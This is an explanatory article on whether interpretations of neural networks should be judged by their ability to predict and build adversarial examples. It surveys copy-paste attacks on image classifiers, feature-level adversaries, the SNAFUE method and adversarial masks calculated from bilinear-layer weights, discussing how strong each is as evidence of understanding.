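# Producing adversarial examples as a test of whether a neural network has been understood

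## What is the claim that an interpretation should help to break the network?

The adversarial criterion is a standard for judging interpretations of neural networks. An interpretation is a human-readable claim about what a network, or part of it, computes. Under the criterion, an interpretation is better if it lets people predict, and then build, inputs on which the network fails. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued for a broader standard that includes this one in a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence.

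### Classifiers, features and interpretations

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, and returns a class score for each category. The category with the highest score is its answer. Layers of simple units called neurons compute the scores from the pixels. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes on the result, called its activation. A training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time over many labelled pictures until most of the answers are right, so the engineers get a working program without having written it or chosen its weights by hand. Language models work similarly, but they take in pieces of text (tokens) instead of pixels and return a score for every token that might come next.

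A feature is a property of the input that some part of the network's activity tracks, such as a curved edge, fur, or, in a model trained on computer code, an open bracket. Features do not correspond one-to-one with neurons. One neuron may fire for both cats and cars, and one feature may be spread over many neurons. Interpretations therefore differ in what they describe. "This neuron detects dogs" describes a single neuron, while other interpretations describe a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced a circuit of 7 nodes and 4 connections that a small language model uses to choose how to close a Python list.

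An interpretation of a network goes further than the observations behind it. Calling a unit a dog detector implies that it will respond to dogs in snow and dogs in cartoons but not to wolves, even if none of these appeared in the pictures that suggested the name.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a network give a wrong answer where a human would judge correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the term more narrowly, for an ordinary input with a small worst-case change that leads a network to a confident error. In the paper's best-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change that no human viewer would notice.

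If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixel values, *s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, an attacker could raise it by adding a tiny amount ε to every pixel value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every one with a negative weight. The score would rise by ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|), which is ε*mn* if *m* is the average size of a weight. The rise grows with the number of pixel values, and a colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 of them. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work. The attacker uses the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as each pixel changes, in place of the weights.

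Software computes gradients automatically, so the attacker doesn't need to know what any neuron does. An optimised attack, meaning one found by automatic search, is therefore not evidence by itself that anyone has understood anything. In a hand-built attack, a person derives the adversarial example from an interpretation by reasoning or direct calculation, without searching on the network. For example, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, constructed adversarial examples for image classifiers from patterns they had calculated from the weights alone.

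An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. The change to the input can be large and visible. For example, pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee counts, as long as a person would still see a bee.

### The dog neuron

A classifier's answers can be checked against the labels people have given the test pictures, but there is usually no known correct answer against which to check an interpretation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats descriptions of network parts as hypotheses that still need validating. Researchers have a known answer only in artificial cases, such as toy networks whose workings they know in advance or networks in which they have planted a flaw.

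The complaint that the field skips validation is older. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which Casper co-wrote, surveyed more than 300 works and found that a great many went no further than inspecting a method's output, although very plausible explanations often fail simple sanity checks. Casper later took a small unbiased sample, consisting of every paper with "interpretability" in its title accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. There were four, and in his judgement none had an evaluation that an engineer would find compelling. One paper supported its method by remarking that its maps of important image regions were "obviously" better than the alternatives.

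To show what he wanted instead, Casper imagined a researcher studying one neuron in an image classifier. The researcher uses feature visualisation, a technique for generating a picture that excites a chosen neuron, and the picture looks like dogs. Calling this a dog neuron on that evidence alone would rest on intuition. The researcher then runs photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. Casper is still not convinced, because the neuron could be doing something much more complicated and nobody has yet done anything useful with the interpretation. Finally, the researcher ablates the neuron, or switches it off, and the network stops classifying dogs correctly but performs as before on everything else. Casper is impressed by this result, which also holds for dog pictures unlike those the network was trained on.

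The decisive step here is an edit to the network. There is no adversarial example anywhere in the story.

Evidence from interventions is also less decisive than it looks. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that the same intervention effect can fit different accounts of what a component does. In their example from neuroscience, a zebra finch's singing breaks down at once if experimenters abruptly silence a certain song region, but it recovers after a permanent lesion. The results differ because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream. Something similar happens in language models. When researchers ablate an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

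The dog neuron, for example, may raise the "dog" score, or it may only lower the "wolf" score, so that the network mistakes dogs for wolves once the neuron is removed. Both accounts predict the result of the ablation, but they give different predictions for a picture of a sofa with a pattern stuck on it that excites the neuron but that no person would take for a dog. If the neuron raises the "dog" score strongly enough, the network will classify the sofa as a dog. If the neuron only lowers the "wolf" score, the network will still classify it as a sofa. Hu and colleagues ask for predictions that distinguish between accounts in this way, though they do not require the predicted behavior to be a failure.

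### Where attacks fall among Casper's three kinds of evidence

Casper's general rule is that an interpretability tool should help people do something an engineer would care about, and he accepts three kinds of demonstration. People can use the tool to make novel predictions about inputs unlike the training data, to guide edits that change the network's behaviour in an intended way, or to reverse-engineer a network that does a nontrivial task and replace it with something simpler, such as a short program or a decision tree. He considers the list complete because one can work on the inputs, work on the system, or get rid of it.

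"Novel predictions" is one of three headings, and it covers designing adversaries, discovering trojans (flaws that someone has planted, each set off by a particular trigger), and making any other prediction about unusual inputs.

Adversarial examples are still worth singling out as a test because a particular error is much harder to predict than a correct answer. A well-trained classifier gets most ordinary pictures right, so anyone can predict its answer to a clear photograph of a dog without knowing what happens inside. But if there are 1,000 categories, someone who correctly predicts which wrong answer the classifier will give has probably not been lucky. Such a prediction comes close to what philosophers of science call a severe test, one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. An untargeted attack is a much less severe test, since networks are brittle and many careless changes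 will produce some error.

Casper gave a more practical reason in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He said that engineers can run the network on inputs they already have and see what it does, so an interpretation is useful when the inputs that matter are ones nobody has collected.

### How strong is the claim?

People who connect understanding a network with breaking it may mean that a working attack is some evidence of understanding, that it is sufficient for understanding, or that an interpretation deserves no credit without one.

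The evidential reading is the common one. Sharkey and colleagues list handcrafted adversarial examples as one of several ways to validate a description. Pearce and colleagues present theirs as demonstrating the "causal importance" of patterns read off the weights. Räuker and colleagues say that designing adversaries with an interpretability tool rigorously demonstrates the tool's usefulness, and Casper also writes mostly about tools. But a tool can be useful overall even if some of the interpretations it suggests are wrong, so evidence that it often helps people find failures does not automatically support the next claim someone makes with it.

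The closest text to the sufficiency reading is Casper's remark to Filan that you have understood a network very well if you are "able to understand it enough to exploit it". This claim is safe but not very informative, because its condition already includes understanding. If the condition were only being able to exploit the network, gradient search would be a counterexample, since it can find adversarial examples without any understanding of the network.

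Filan suggested the converse, that a good enough adversary must in some sense "understand" its target. His example was a program that researchers at FAR AI, a safety research organisation, trained to beat the strongest Go-playing systems. The program was generally a poor player, and Filan estimated that a beginner could beat it after a day or two of lessons. But a decent human player could study its games and copy the winning strategy, which Filan took as a good sign that the person had understood something about the victim. In this case, people gained that understanding only after a search had found the attack. Casper said only that knowing a certain class of inputs fools a network is "not unlike an interpretation", though perhaps not a rich or mechanistic one. So the sufficiency claim is most defensible when the attack was derived from the interpretation, and even then it covers only the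 part of the network's behaviour that the attack exploits.

On the strictest reading, the necessity reading, an interpretation earns credit only if it helps someone attack the network. Casper's list rules this out, because the dog neuron earns credit through ablation and a successful replacement program would earn it without anybody breaking anything. Räuker and colleagues come closer to the necessity reading when they write that interpretability techniques can be evaluated only to the extent that they help users make testable predictions. That is a necessary condition, but the predictions need not concern failures. They could include, for example, that a neuron will not activate on cats.

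The strict reading would also discard evidence that most researchers value. When Gao and colleagues froze every node outside a circuit at its average activation, the model still did its task. When they removed the circuit's own nodes, performance collapsed. If attacks were necessary, even both results together wouldn't count as evidence until someone found an input that the circuit gets wrong. A defender of the strict reading therefore needs to argue that false interpretations pass such tests too easily. Hu and colleagues provide part of that argument, but their point about rival accounts also applies to successful attacks.

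### The criterion as a procedure

The adversarial criterion is a way to confirm an interpretation, and it doesn't help researchers come up with one. Casper told Filan that he considers finding hypotheses about a network's mechanism the hard part, about as hard as getting a computer to write a program from a specification. He considers confirming them tractable. A researcher can apply the criterion in four steps.

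1. State the interpretation before attempting any attack, and state it so that it could be wrong. "This neuron has to do with dogs" excludes almost nothing. "This neuron raises the 'dog' score whenever this pattern is present, whatever else is in the picture" excludes a great deal.

2. Derive a failing input from it. Gao and colleagues describe their bracket circuit as averaging a signal over all the preceding text, and it follows that a long enough text should dilute the signal. A good derivation also specifies which wrong answer will appear and which similar inputs should cause no trouble.

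3. Build the input without search on the network. Hand work is no guarantee of this. Someone who tries two hundred pasted patches and reports the three that worked has carried out a search, only slowly. The remedy is to fix the number of attempts beforehand and report them all. The interpretation itself may have come from an automatic search, as long as nobody tunes the final input against the network's scores.

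4. Compare the result with baselines. Random changes of the same size show how brittle the network is anyway. People who work without the interpretation, or with a simpler tool, show how much it contributed.

Researchers most easily leave out the comparison with existing methods, perhaps because a striking example seems not to need one. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, criticised a paper from the AI company Anthropic for this. The paper was on sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting a network's activity into many separate features. Casper had published ten predictions about what it would achieve. By his own scoring, it achieved the first three, which included a proof of concept on a useful type of task, and none of the other seven. A reader objected that the Anthropic team had used features to steer the model's behaviour, which looked practical enough. Casper replied that the team had not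 started with a predetermined set of edits or compared its edits with what existing methods could do. He granted that a fair comparison would be difficult because the method needs so much computation up front, but said it was still needed.

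## How do copy-paste attacks test what an image classifier has learned?

In a copy-paste attack, someone pastes one natural image into another so that the classifier identifies something that is in neither. If someone pastes a baseball into a photograph of a whale, the label "great white shark" would count, but "baseball" would not, because the picture does contain a baseball. Hardly anyone would predict the shark error without some idea of how the network recognises sharks.

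Copy-paste attacks suit the adversarial criterion because the person building them has little freedom. An optimised attack can contain fine patterns that nobody can describe, so its success does not show which property of the image mattered. A photograph of a baseball is unlikely to contain such a pattern. The person also had a reason for choosing that photograph, and the result is evidence for or against that reason.

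### The baseball and the shark

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They studied InceptionV1, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each, as a list of perhaps 512 numbers. They then used software to lay out the lists on a plane, with similar ones close together, and divided the plane into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the lists and used feature visualisation to generate a picture that would produce the average. Together, the pictures form an atlas, a map of neurons that fire in combination.

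The team also estimated how much each combination contributes to each class. They multiplied each activation by the rate at which the class's score changes with it, then added up the products. For a list of activations *h* and a class score *s*, this estimate is *h* · ∇*ₕs*. To compare two similar classes, they arranged the pictures by the difference between the two contributions.

When the team compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side came from activations that also contributed to several kinds of ball, especially "baseball". The team thought a single detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". They found a similar overlap when comparing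 "snorkel" with "scuba diver", where the network seemed to recognise air tanks with its detectors for steam locomotives.

A third comparison, of "frying pan" with "wok", showed that the classifier associated noodles with woks. The likely cause was different this time, because noodles don't look like a wok but probably appeared with woks more often than with frying pans in the training set. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* lists both problems, spurious correlations and features that two classes share, among those the method can help people discover. Adding noodles lowered the "frying pan" score less than the other pasted objects had lowered the original scores in their photographs. The team pointed out that the noodle pictures also lay nearer the middle of the map, where the two classes differ less. Getting the relative size of effects right is a harder test for an interpretation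 than getting only their direction right, although the team noted this match after seeing the result.

Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two images out of five, or one in two if the team could choose the best corner and size for each image. The team compared every patch with a patch of random noise to check that the patches weren't working just by covering up the whale. Two in five is a good rate for a specific wrong answer out of 1,000 categories, but the number of categories overstates the difficulty, since "great white shark" is an obvious candidate for a misread whale. The team tested only one network and warned that many comparisons yield no working patch. They also said that optimised patches work far more reliably, but they were interested in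 their own because people had made them from an understanding of the model.

### Describing single neurons

Someone viewing an atlas has to decide what each picture shows. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated this step for single neurons. They examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs by scene, such as "corridor" or "swimming hole". They used a second set of photographs in which human annotators had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,105 concepts. For each neuron, they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5% and searched for the description that best matched those places. They scored each match by intersection over union, which is the area covered by both the neuron and the description divided by the area covered by at least one of them.

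The descriptions are logical formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. An earlier method that allowed only one concept per neuron labeled one neuron "bullring". The longer formulas show that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. Another neuron's formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and found that 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

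These neurons feed directly into the class scores, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how much the neuron contributes to that class's score. Mu and Andreas chose a neuron with a large weight for some class, found a concept in its formula that has nothing to do with the class, and added that concept to a photograph. One neuron that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos, so they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, and the classifier's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Adding a cradle to a street scene changed the prediction to "fire escape", and adding laundry machines to a forest path changed it to "viaduct".

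They also varied the size and position of the pasted object. If it was too small, the classifier usually kept its original answer. The igloo worked quite reliably at other sizes and positions, the cradle less so, and the laundry machines sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct".

The recipe also worked on a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons responds to "nobody" and makes the answer "contradiction" more likely. Given a premise about three women preparing a meal, the model wrongly classified "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" as a contradiction.

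Some of the image attacks also fooled other networks trained on the same photographs. The non-blue-water neuron contributes to "swimming hole", and when Mu and Andreas turned the water in such a scene blue, several networks classified it as "grotto". Mu and Andreas took this as a sign of bias in the training data. If so, the attack is weaker evidence about the neuron, since networks without it make the same error. The igloo attack did not fool the other networks, so it is stronger evidence of a cause inside the network they had analyzed.

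An attack can also succeed when the description of a neuron is very incomplete. The average match between neuron and description was 0.059 with one concept per neuron and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Even with the longer formulas, neuron and formula shared only about a tenth of the combined area they covered. The igloo attack needs only one term of the formula to be right, so its success is little evidence that the other terms are right.

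La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) objected that Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, and extended the method to lower ranges in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Mu and Andreas also used beam search, which keeps only the ten best partial formulas at each step and can miss the best complete one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces beam search with a search guaranteed to find the best-matching formula.

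Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, used ordinary phrases instead of formulas. Their program, MILAN, takes the 15 images that excite a neuron most, with the active regions marked, and chooses the phrase *d* with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*),

where *E* is the set of marked regions. The first term is high for phrases that a person would probably use for these regions. The second counts against phrases that would suit almost any neuron, and λ, which the team set to 0.2, controls how much. Models trained on about 60,000 human descriptions supply the probabilities.

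The team suspected that neurons whose descriptions contain very dissimilar words would make a network fragile. They picked a neuron whose description included both animals and vehicles and which had large weights for "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". Then they chose three photographs without animals or vehicles and pasted objects into them. When they added a military vehicle, the network classified the picture as "amphibian", which the team presented as a vehicle producing an animal class.

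In ImageNet, however, "amphibian" is a vehicle. The category's full label is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and frogs and salamanders have their own categories. The network's answer was therefore something similar to the object in the image. The neuron may still mix animals with vehicles, as its weight for "hermit crab" suggests, but this image isn't evidence that it does. A test that depends on an unrelated error requires someone to judge correctly that the error is unrelated.

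### Written words

The pasted image can also be text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images together with text. One of CLIP's neurons responds to finance, firing for both pictures of piggy banks and the characters "$$$". OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes how the team got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by making this neuron fire. OpenAI calls such tricks typographic attacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* gives two simpler examples. CLIP classifies an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod, and it classifies a dog as a pizza because the word "pizza" is in the picture.

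These examples differ in how well they test the interpretation. Anyone who knows that CLIP responds to written words could think of the iPod note without examining any neurons. Dollar signs don't spell "piggy bank", so predicting that error depends more on knowing about the finance neuron.

Hernandez and colleagues used the same weakness to test whether their descriptions could guide a repair. They trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training pictures. On test pictures with a random, usually wrong, name in the corner, the classifier was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 percentage points. The team had used those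 same pictures to decide how many units to delete, and when they decided without the pictures, the gain was 3.1 points. When they ignored the descriptions and chose from all the units by their effect on ordinary accuracy, the gain was less than one point. This comparison isolates what the descriptions contributed, which the test with the pasted vehicle could not have done even with a better label.

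### Starting from the error

A description of a neuron leads to whatever errors that neuron can cause. Someone who wants to know what would make this classifier take a bee for a fly has to work in the other direction. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, did so with the help of BigGAN, an image generator. A generator turns a list of numbers into a picture through a series of layers, and the activations in those layers form an internal code for the picture. Small changes to pixels usually look like noise, but changes to the code alter shapes, textures and objects, so a person has a chance of describing them. The team called the results feature-level adversaries, and used three variants against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

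- **Patch:** The generator produces a small square picture, and software inserts it into a photograph. The patch takes up one sixteenth of the image.
- **Region:** The software replaces a square block of the code of a generated picture, through the full depth of one layer. The remaining layers then draw the whole picture with the change built into the scene. The block stays in the same place throughout training.
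- **Generalised patch:** The software compares a picture before and after a region attack, smooths the differences and cuts out the tenth of the pixels that changed most. The cut-out can have any shape and can go anywhere in another photograph.

In every variant, gradient descent adjusts a change δ to the code so as to minimise the average, over *x*, *t* and *l*, of

CE[*C*(*a*), target] + *R*(*a*), where *a* = *A*(*x*, δ, *t*, *l*).

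Here *x* is a source image, *t* a random distortion such as blurring, *l* the place where a patch goes, and *A* the procedure that combines them with δ into the attacked image *a*. *C* is the classifier under attack, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when *C* gives the target class a high probability. Because of the averaging, δ has to work on many images and under many distortions, so it cannot depend on details peculiar to one photograph.

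The other part of the loss, *R*, controls what the change looks like:

*R*(*a*) = λ₁TV(*a*) + λ₂*L*[*D*(*p*)] + λ₃*H*[*C′*(*p*)] − λ₄CE[*C′*(*p*), target],

where *p* is the patch by itself, enlarged to a full picture, and each λ sets the weight of its term.

- TV(*a*), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low discourages fine-grained noise.
- *L*[*D*(*p*)] comes from the discriminator *D*, a network that distinguishes generated pictures from real ones. It is large when *D* classifies the patch as fake, so minimising it makes the patch more realistic.
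- *H*[*C′*(*p*)] is the entropy of the answer that a second classifier, *C′*, gives for the patch. It is high when *C′* spreads its probability over many classes, so minimising it makes the patch look like one definite thing.
- The final cross-entropy has a minus sign, so minimising *R* makes it larger. This steers the patch away from anything that *C′* would classify as the target.

All the attacks include a total variation term. The other three terms are optional "disguise" terms, which together favour a patch that looks like a real object of some kind other than the target. The kind of object emerges in training and isn't chosen by anyone. The team wanted to show people what sort of realistic feature can cause the mistake, not to deceive them. Sometimes the disguised patch still resembled the target. One patch with the target "pufferfish" is clearly a picture of a crane, but it has colouring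 like a pufferfish's, which may be what remains visible when the patch is small.

To measure the strength of the patches, Casper and colleagues generated attacks with random target classes until they had 250 patches that the network did not classify as the target when given the patch alone. They averaged each patch's effect over 100 source images, and did the same for patches made with parts of the method removed. Plain pixel patches, made without the generator or the disguise terms, had the weakest effect. As a control, the team pasted in natural photographs of the target class, shrunk to the size of a patch. The network's mean confidence in the target was 0.0024 for these, and 0.0018 for pieces cut from the middle of such photographs. Small pictures of the target therefore have almost no effect, so a faint resemblance to the target can't explain the effect of the generated patches.

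The team also made 100 new patches, printed the ten with the highest mean confidence, and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster, that the network classified correctly without a patch. Across the 90 photographs, mean confidence in the target class was 0.312. This was more than half of what the same patches had achieved on the computer, so the patterns still work when lighting, angle and ink change. The standard deviation was 0.318, slightly larger than the mean, so results varied a great deal even among the best ten of 100.

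### From coloured balls to a traffic light

Even a robust patch is still an optimised attack, and it first provides a hypothesis about the network. When the team optimised an ordinary pixel patch to make the network classify bees as flies, they got a dense pattern without recognisable objects. The feature-level patch for the same error contained coloured circles, which the team interpreted to mean that "bee features plus colorful balls implies a fly". This interpretation describes the whole network's behaviour without mentioning any neuron.

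The team pointed out that the interpretation could be wrong even though the patch worked. The coloured balls might cause the error, or they might only accompany some pattern that people overlook. A natural object with coloured discs can help decide between these explanations, because it is unlikely to contain the hidden pattern as well. When the team pasted a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, the network's classification changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

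For such tests the team switched off the disguise terms, generated several adversaries for a pair of classes and looked through them for motifs that resembled natural objects. In one other case they noticed blue in the patches that turned Indian elephants into African ones, and found that blue objects had the same effect. In all but one case they tried up to ten natural patches per attack, which makes a lucky success more likely. They had 50 images of each source class and showed results for the six on which the pasted object most raised confidence in the target.

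Six selected images are not enough to estimate how often adding a traffic light makes the network classify a bee as a fly. The 0.0024 control does not help much, because it used random target classes. Bees and flies look alike, and a photograph that the network classifies as a bee with only 55% confidence may need just a small change to be classified as a fly. A closer control would be to paste an object of the same size without coloured discs, such as a grey letterbox, into the same 50 bee images. Casper and colleagues called their evaluation a proof of concept.

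They compared their method with a simpler one, feature visualisation, by generating pictures that maximised each class's score and looking in them for the features that had worked in the attacks. The fly pictures showed little that resembled a traffic light, and the African elephant pictures were no bluer than the Indian ones. This is stronger evidence that the features were missing because the team already knew what to look for. They explain this by saying that a picture of a typical fly shows what flies look like to the network in general, whereas their patches show what has to be added to a bee for the network to classify it as a fly. Consistent with this, the patches that changed the classification from traffic light to fly looked different from those that changed it from bee to fly.

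*Adversarial Doodles* (Nara and Matsui, 2023) also derives a rule from an attack pattern, this time using drawings. Its program optimises a few black curves on a photograph until a classifier errs, while randomly shifting and distorting the curves to imitate an unsteady hand. One result suggested that three small circles on a helicopter make a ResNet-50 classify it as an aeroplane. People then fooled the network again by drawing circles by hand on other helicopter photographs, following only that rule. The program had searched for any wrong answer, so the prediction of "aeroplane" came from interpreting the result, not from the attack's objective.

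### Automating the search for natural images

To find the traffic light, a person had to look at coloured circles and think of a suitable object. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automates this with a four-step method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings).

1. Generate 30 feature-level patches that turn a source class into a target class, and keep the ten strongest.
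2. Run these patches and 265,457 candidate images, nearly all of them natural, through the classifier, and record each one's activations in the second-to-last layer.
3. Select the 300 candidates whose activations are most similar to those of any generated patch. Leave out every candidate for which the target is among the classifier's ten likeliest answers.
4. Paste all 300 at random places into 50 images of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

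In the third step, SNAFUE replaces a person's judgement that a traffic light looks like coloured balls with the network's own measure of similarity, which may not match a human one.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell knew of nine successful copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers, three each from the atlas, the MILAN work and the feature-level adversaries. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine pairs of classes, and in most cases their features were similar to those that people had picked.

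They then attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes towards the five classes the network most often confused it with. This produced 50,000 natural patches, ten for each of 5,000 pairs. They scored each patch by how often the network gave the target answer with the patch, minus how often it gave that answer without it. By this measure, 3,451 patches, or 6.9%, worked on at least half the source images. Many of the sets of patches were easy to describe. For example, cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, young children made it classify tandem bicycles as tricycles, and black and white birds led to "killer whale".

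Pieces cut from photographs of the target class, after the same amount of screening, reached that mark 10.4% of the time. Objects that the network did not classify as the target were about two-thirds as likely to work as pieces of the target. The control also succeeded far more often than the near-zero confidence in the earlier experiment would suggest. Larger patches, similar classes and the choice of the best ten from 300 all make success more likely, whatever the patch shows. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so SNAFUE seems to have chosen its patches using the same images that were used to measure the success rates.

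Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder to find. For 100 pairs of a clothing item and a traffic-related object, such as a street sign or a tow truck, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half the source images, while the generated patches usually did. Either SNAFUE missed the right objects, or the network has weaknesses that no ordinary object can trigger. In the second case, a person could describe a generated patch correctly and still fail to build a copy-paste attack from it.

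### Interpretation after the attack

SNAFUE's images are natural, but they still count as optimised attacks, and the method doesn't require anyone to form a hypothesis. A person may look at the ten winning patches and conclude that adding a cat makes the network classify an envelope as a carton, but only after the network has failed. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell call this having a human "after the loop". The conclusion came from those ten patches, so they can't be used to test it.

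Sometimes it is unclear what to conclude from the patches. Among those that made the classifier mistake a redbone for a vizsla, another breed of dog, several showed brown animals, several showed eyes and noses, and others had blue backgrounds or green grass. Any of these features could have caused the mistake. Other sets of patches had no visible theme. In one set, pictures of African elephants made the classifier mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants. These patches were clearly related to the target class, but the filter meant to remove pictures of the target had missed them.

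The team also tried to automate the description by having BLIP caption each patch and ChatGPT summarise the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. For the black and white birds, the summary mentioned birds but not their colouring, and for a set of striped objects it gave no common theme. People did clearly better, but ChatGPT, then at version 3.5, received only the captions, not the images, so the result is a poor guide to what current models could do.

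The replication of the nine earlier attacks supports the hypotheses behind them, because a search that didn't use those hypotheses found much the same features. It also means that a program can produce an attack as good as the bee with a traffic light. The original attack was a test because someone had predicted that coloured balls would make the classifier label a bee as a fly.

SNAFUE's output can still help people understand a network, and in a separate comparison it was among the best tools for helping them find planted trojans. But a description based on that output must be tested on new images. In the envelope case, someone would take cat pictures that SNAFUE had never screened and paste them into new photographs of envelopes, then repeat this with dogs and with cushions of similar size and colour. If the network classifies the images with cats as "carton" but not the others, the description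 has been used to predict a result that the search did not supply.

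## How can failing inputs be calculated from a bilinear layer's weights?

The copy-paste attacks all began with observing how a classifier responds to particular images. An interpretation taken from the weights would not depend on the choice of images. Such an interpretation is hard to get for most networks because their neurons apply nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so the effect of a weight changes with the input. A bilinear layer has no such function, which allowed Pearce and colleagues to calculate adversarial masks, fixed patterns that push any image towards a chosen class, from the layer's weights without running the network.

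### From two weight matrices to a sum of squares

A bilinear layer multiplies its input *x* by two weight matrices, *W* and *V*, and then multiplies the two results entry by entry:

*g*(*x*) = (*Wx*) ⊙ (*Vx*).

A gated linear unit, a type of layer common in language models, multiplies two factors after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer leaves that function out. Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's co-authors, had suggested in 2023 that this would make the layer easier to interpret.

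Let *p* and *q* be the rows of *W* and *V* that belong to one neuron. The neuron's activation is (*p*·*x*)(*q*·*x*), which equals *x*ᵀ(*pq*ᵀ)*x*. The matrix *pq*ᵀ is the neuron's interaction matrix. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* gives the weight of the product *xᵢxⱼ*. A class score is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, so the interaction matrix for a class is the same weighted sum of the neurons' matrices:

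*Q* = Σₐ *uₐpₐqₐ*ᵀ, and the score is *x*ᵀ*Qx*.

The list of weights *u* is called an output direction. The single matrix *Q* for that direction describes the layer's entire contribution to the score for "3".

*Q* need not be symmetric, but only its symmetric part counts. The entry at (*i*, *j*) multiplies *xᵢxⱼ* and the entry at (*j*, *i*) multiplies *xⱼxᵢ*, which is the same number. Replacing both entries with their average therefore leaves every output unchanged. This is useful because any symmetric matrix splits into simple pieces:

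*Q* = Σᵢ λᵢ*vᵢvᵢ*ᵀ.

The eigenvectors *vᵢ* have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalues λᵢ are real numbers. Substituting this into the score gives

score = Σᵢ λᵢ(*vᵢ*·*x*)².

Each term measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, squares that number, and adds or subtracts the result depending on the sign of the eigenvalue. For example, the output of a neuron that multiplies two inputs can be rewritten as *x*₁*x*₂ = ¼(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − ¼(*x*₁ − *x*₂)². If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, so the output is 1. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the terms cancel and the output is 0.

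### Patterns in handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues attacked networks that classify MNIST's small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Each network has a linear map from the pixels to a shorter list of numbers, one bilinear layer, and a linear map to the ten digit scores. Because the first step is linear, they could convert every eigenvector back into a picture, with positive regions in blue and negative regions in red. An image matches an eigenvector strongly if it overlaps with either the blue regions or the red ones, but overlaps with both cancel out.

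In the illustrated network, each digit has 512 eigenvalues, but only a few are far from zero. The top positive eigenvectors usually show a stroke typical of the digit, or the whole digit. For "5", the first two respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors tend to show something that would make the picture a different digit. For example, a picture containing the first negative pattern for "4" would most likely be a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, the top eigenvectors respond to particular edges, such as the edges of the gap between trouser legs.

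Naming a single eigenvector from its picture can be misleading. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found in *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, that the three images that most strongly activate the top positive eigenvector for "1" are all 4s, so it would be wrong to call that eigenvector a 1 detector. The network probably avoids confusing the two digits because the top negative eigenvector for "1" responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the picture, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks.

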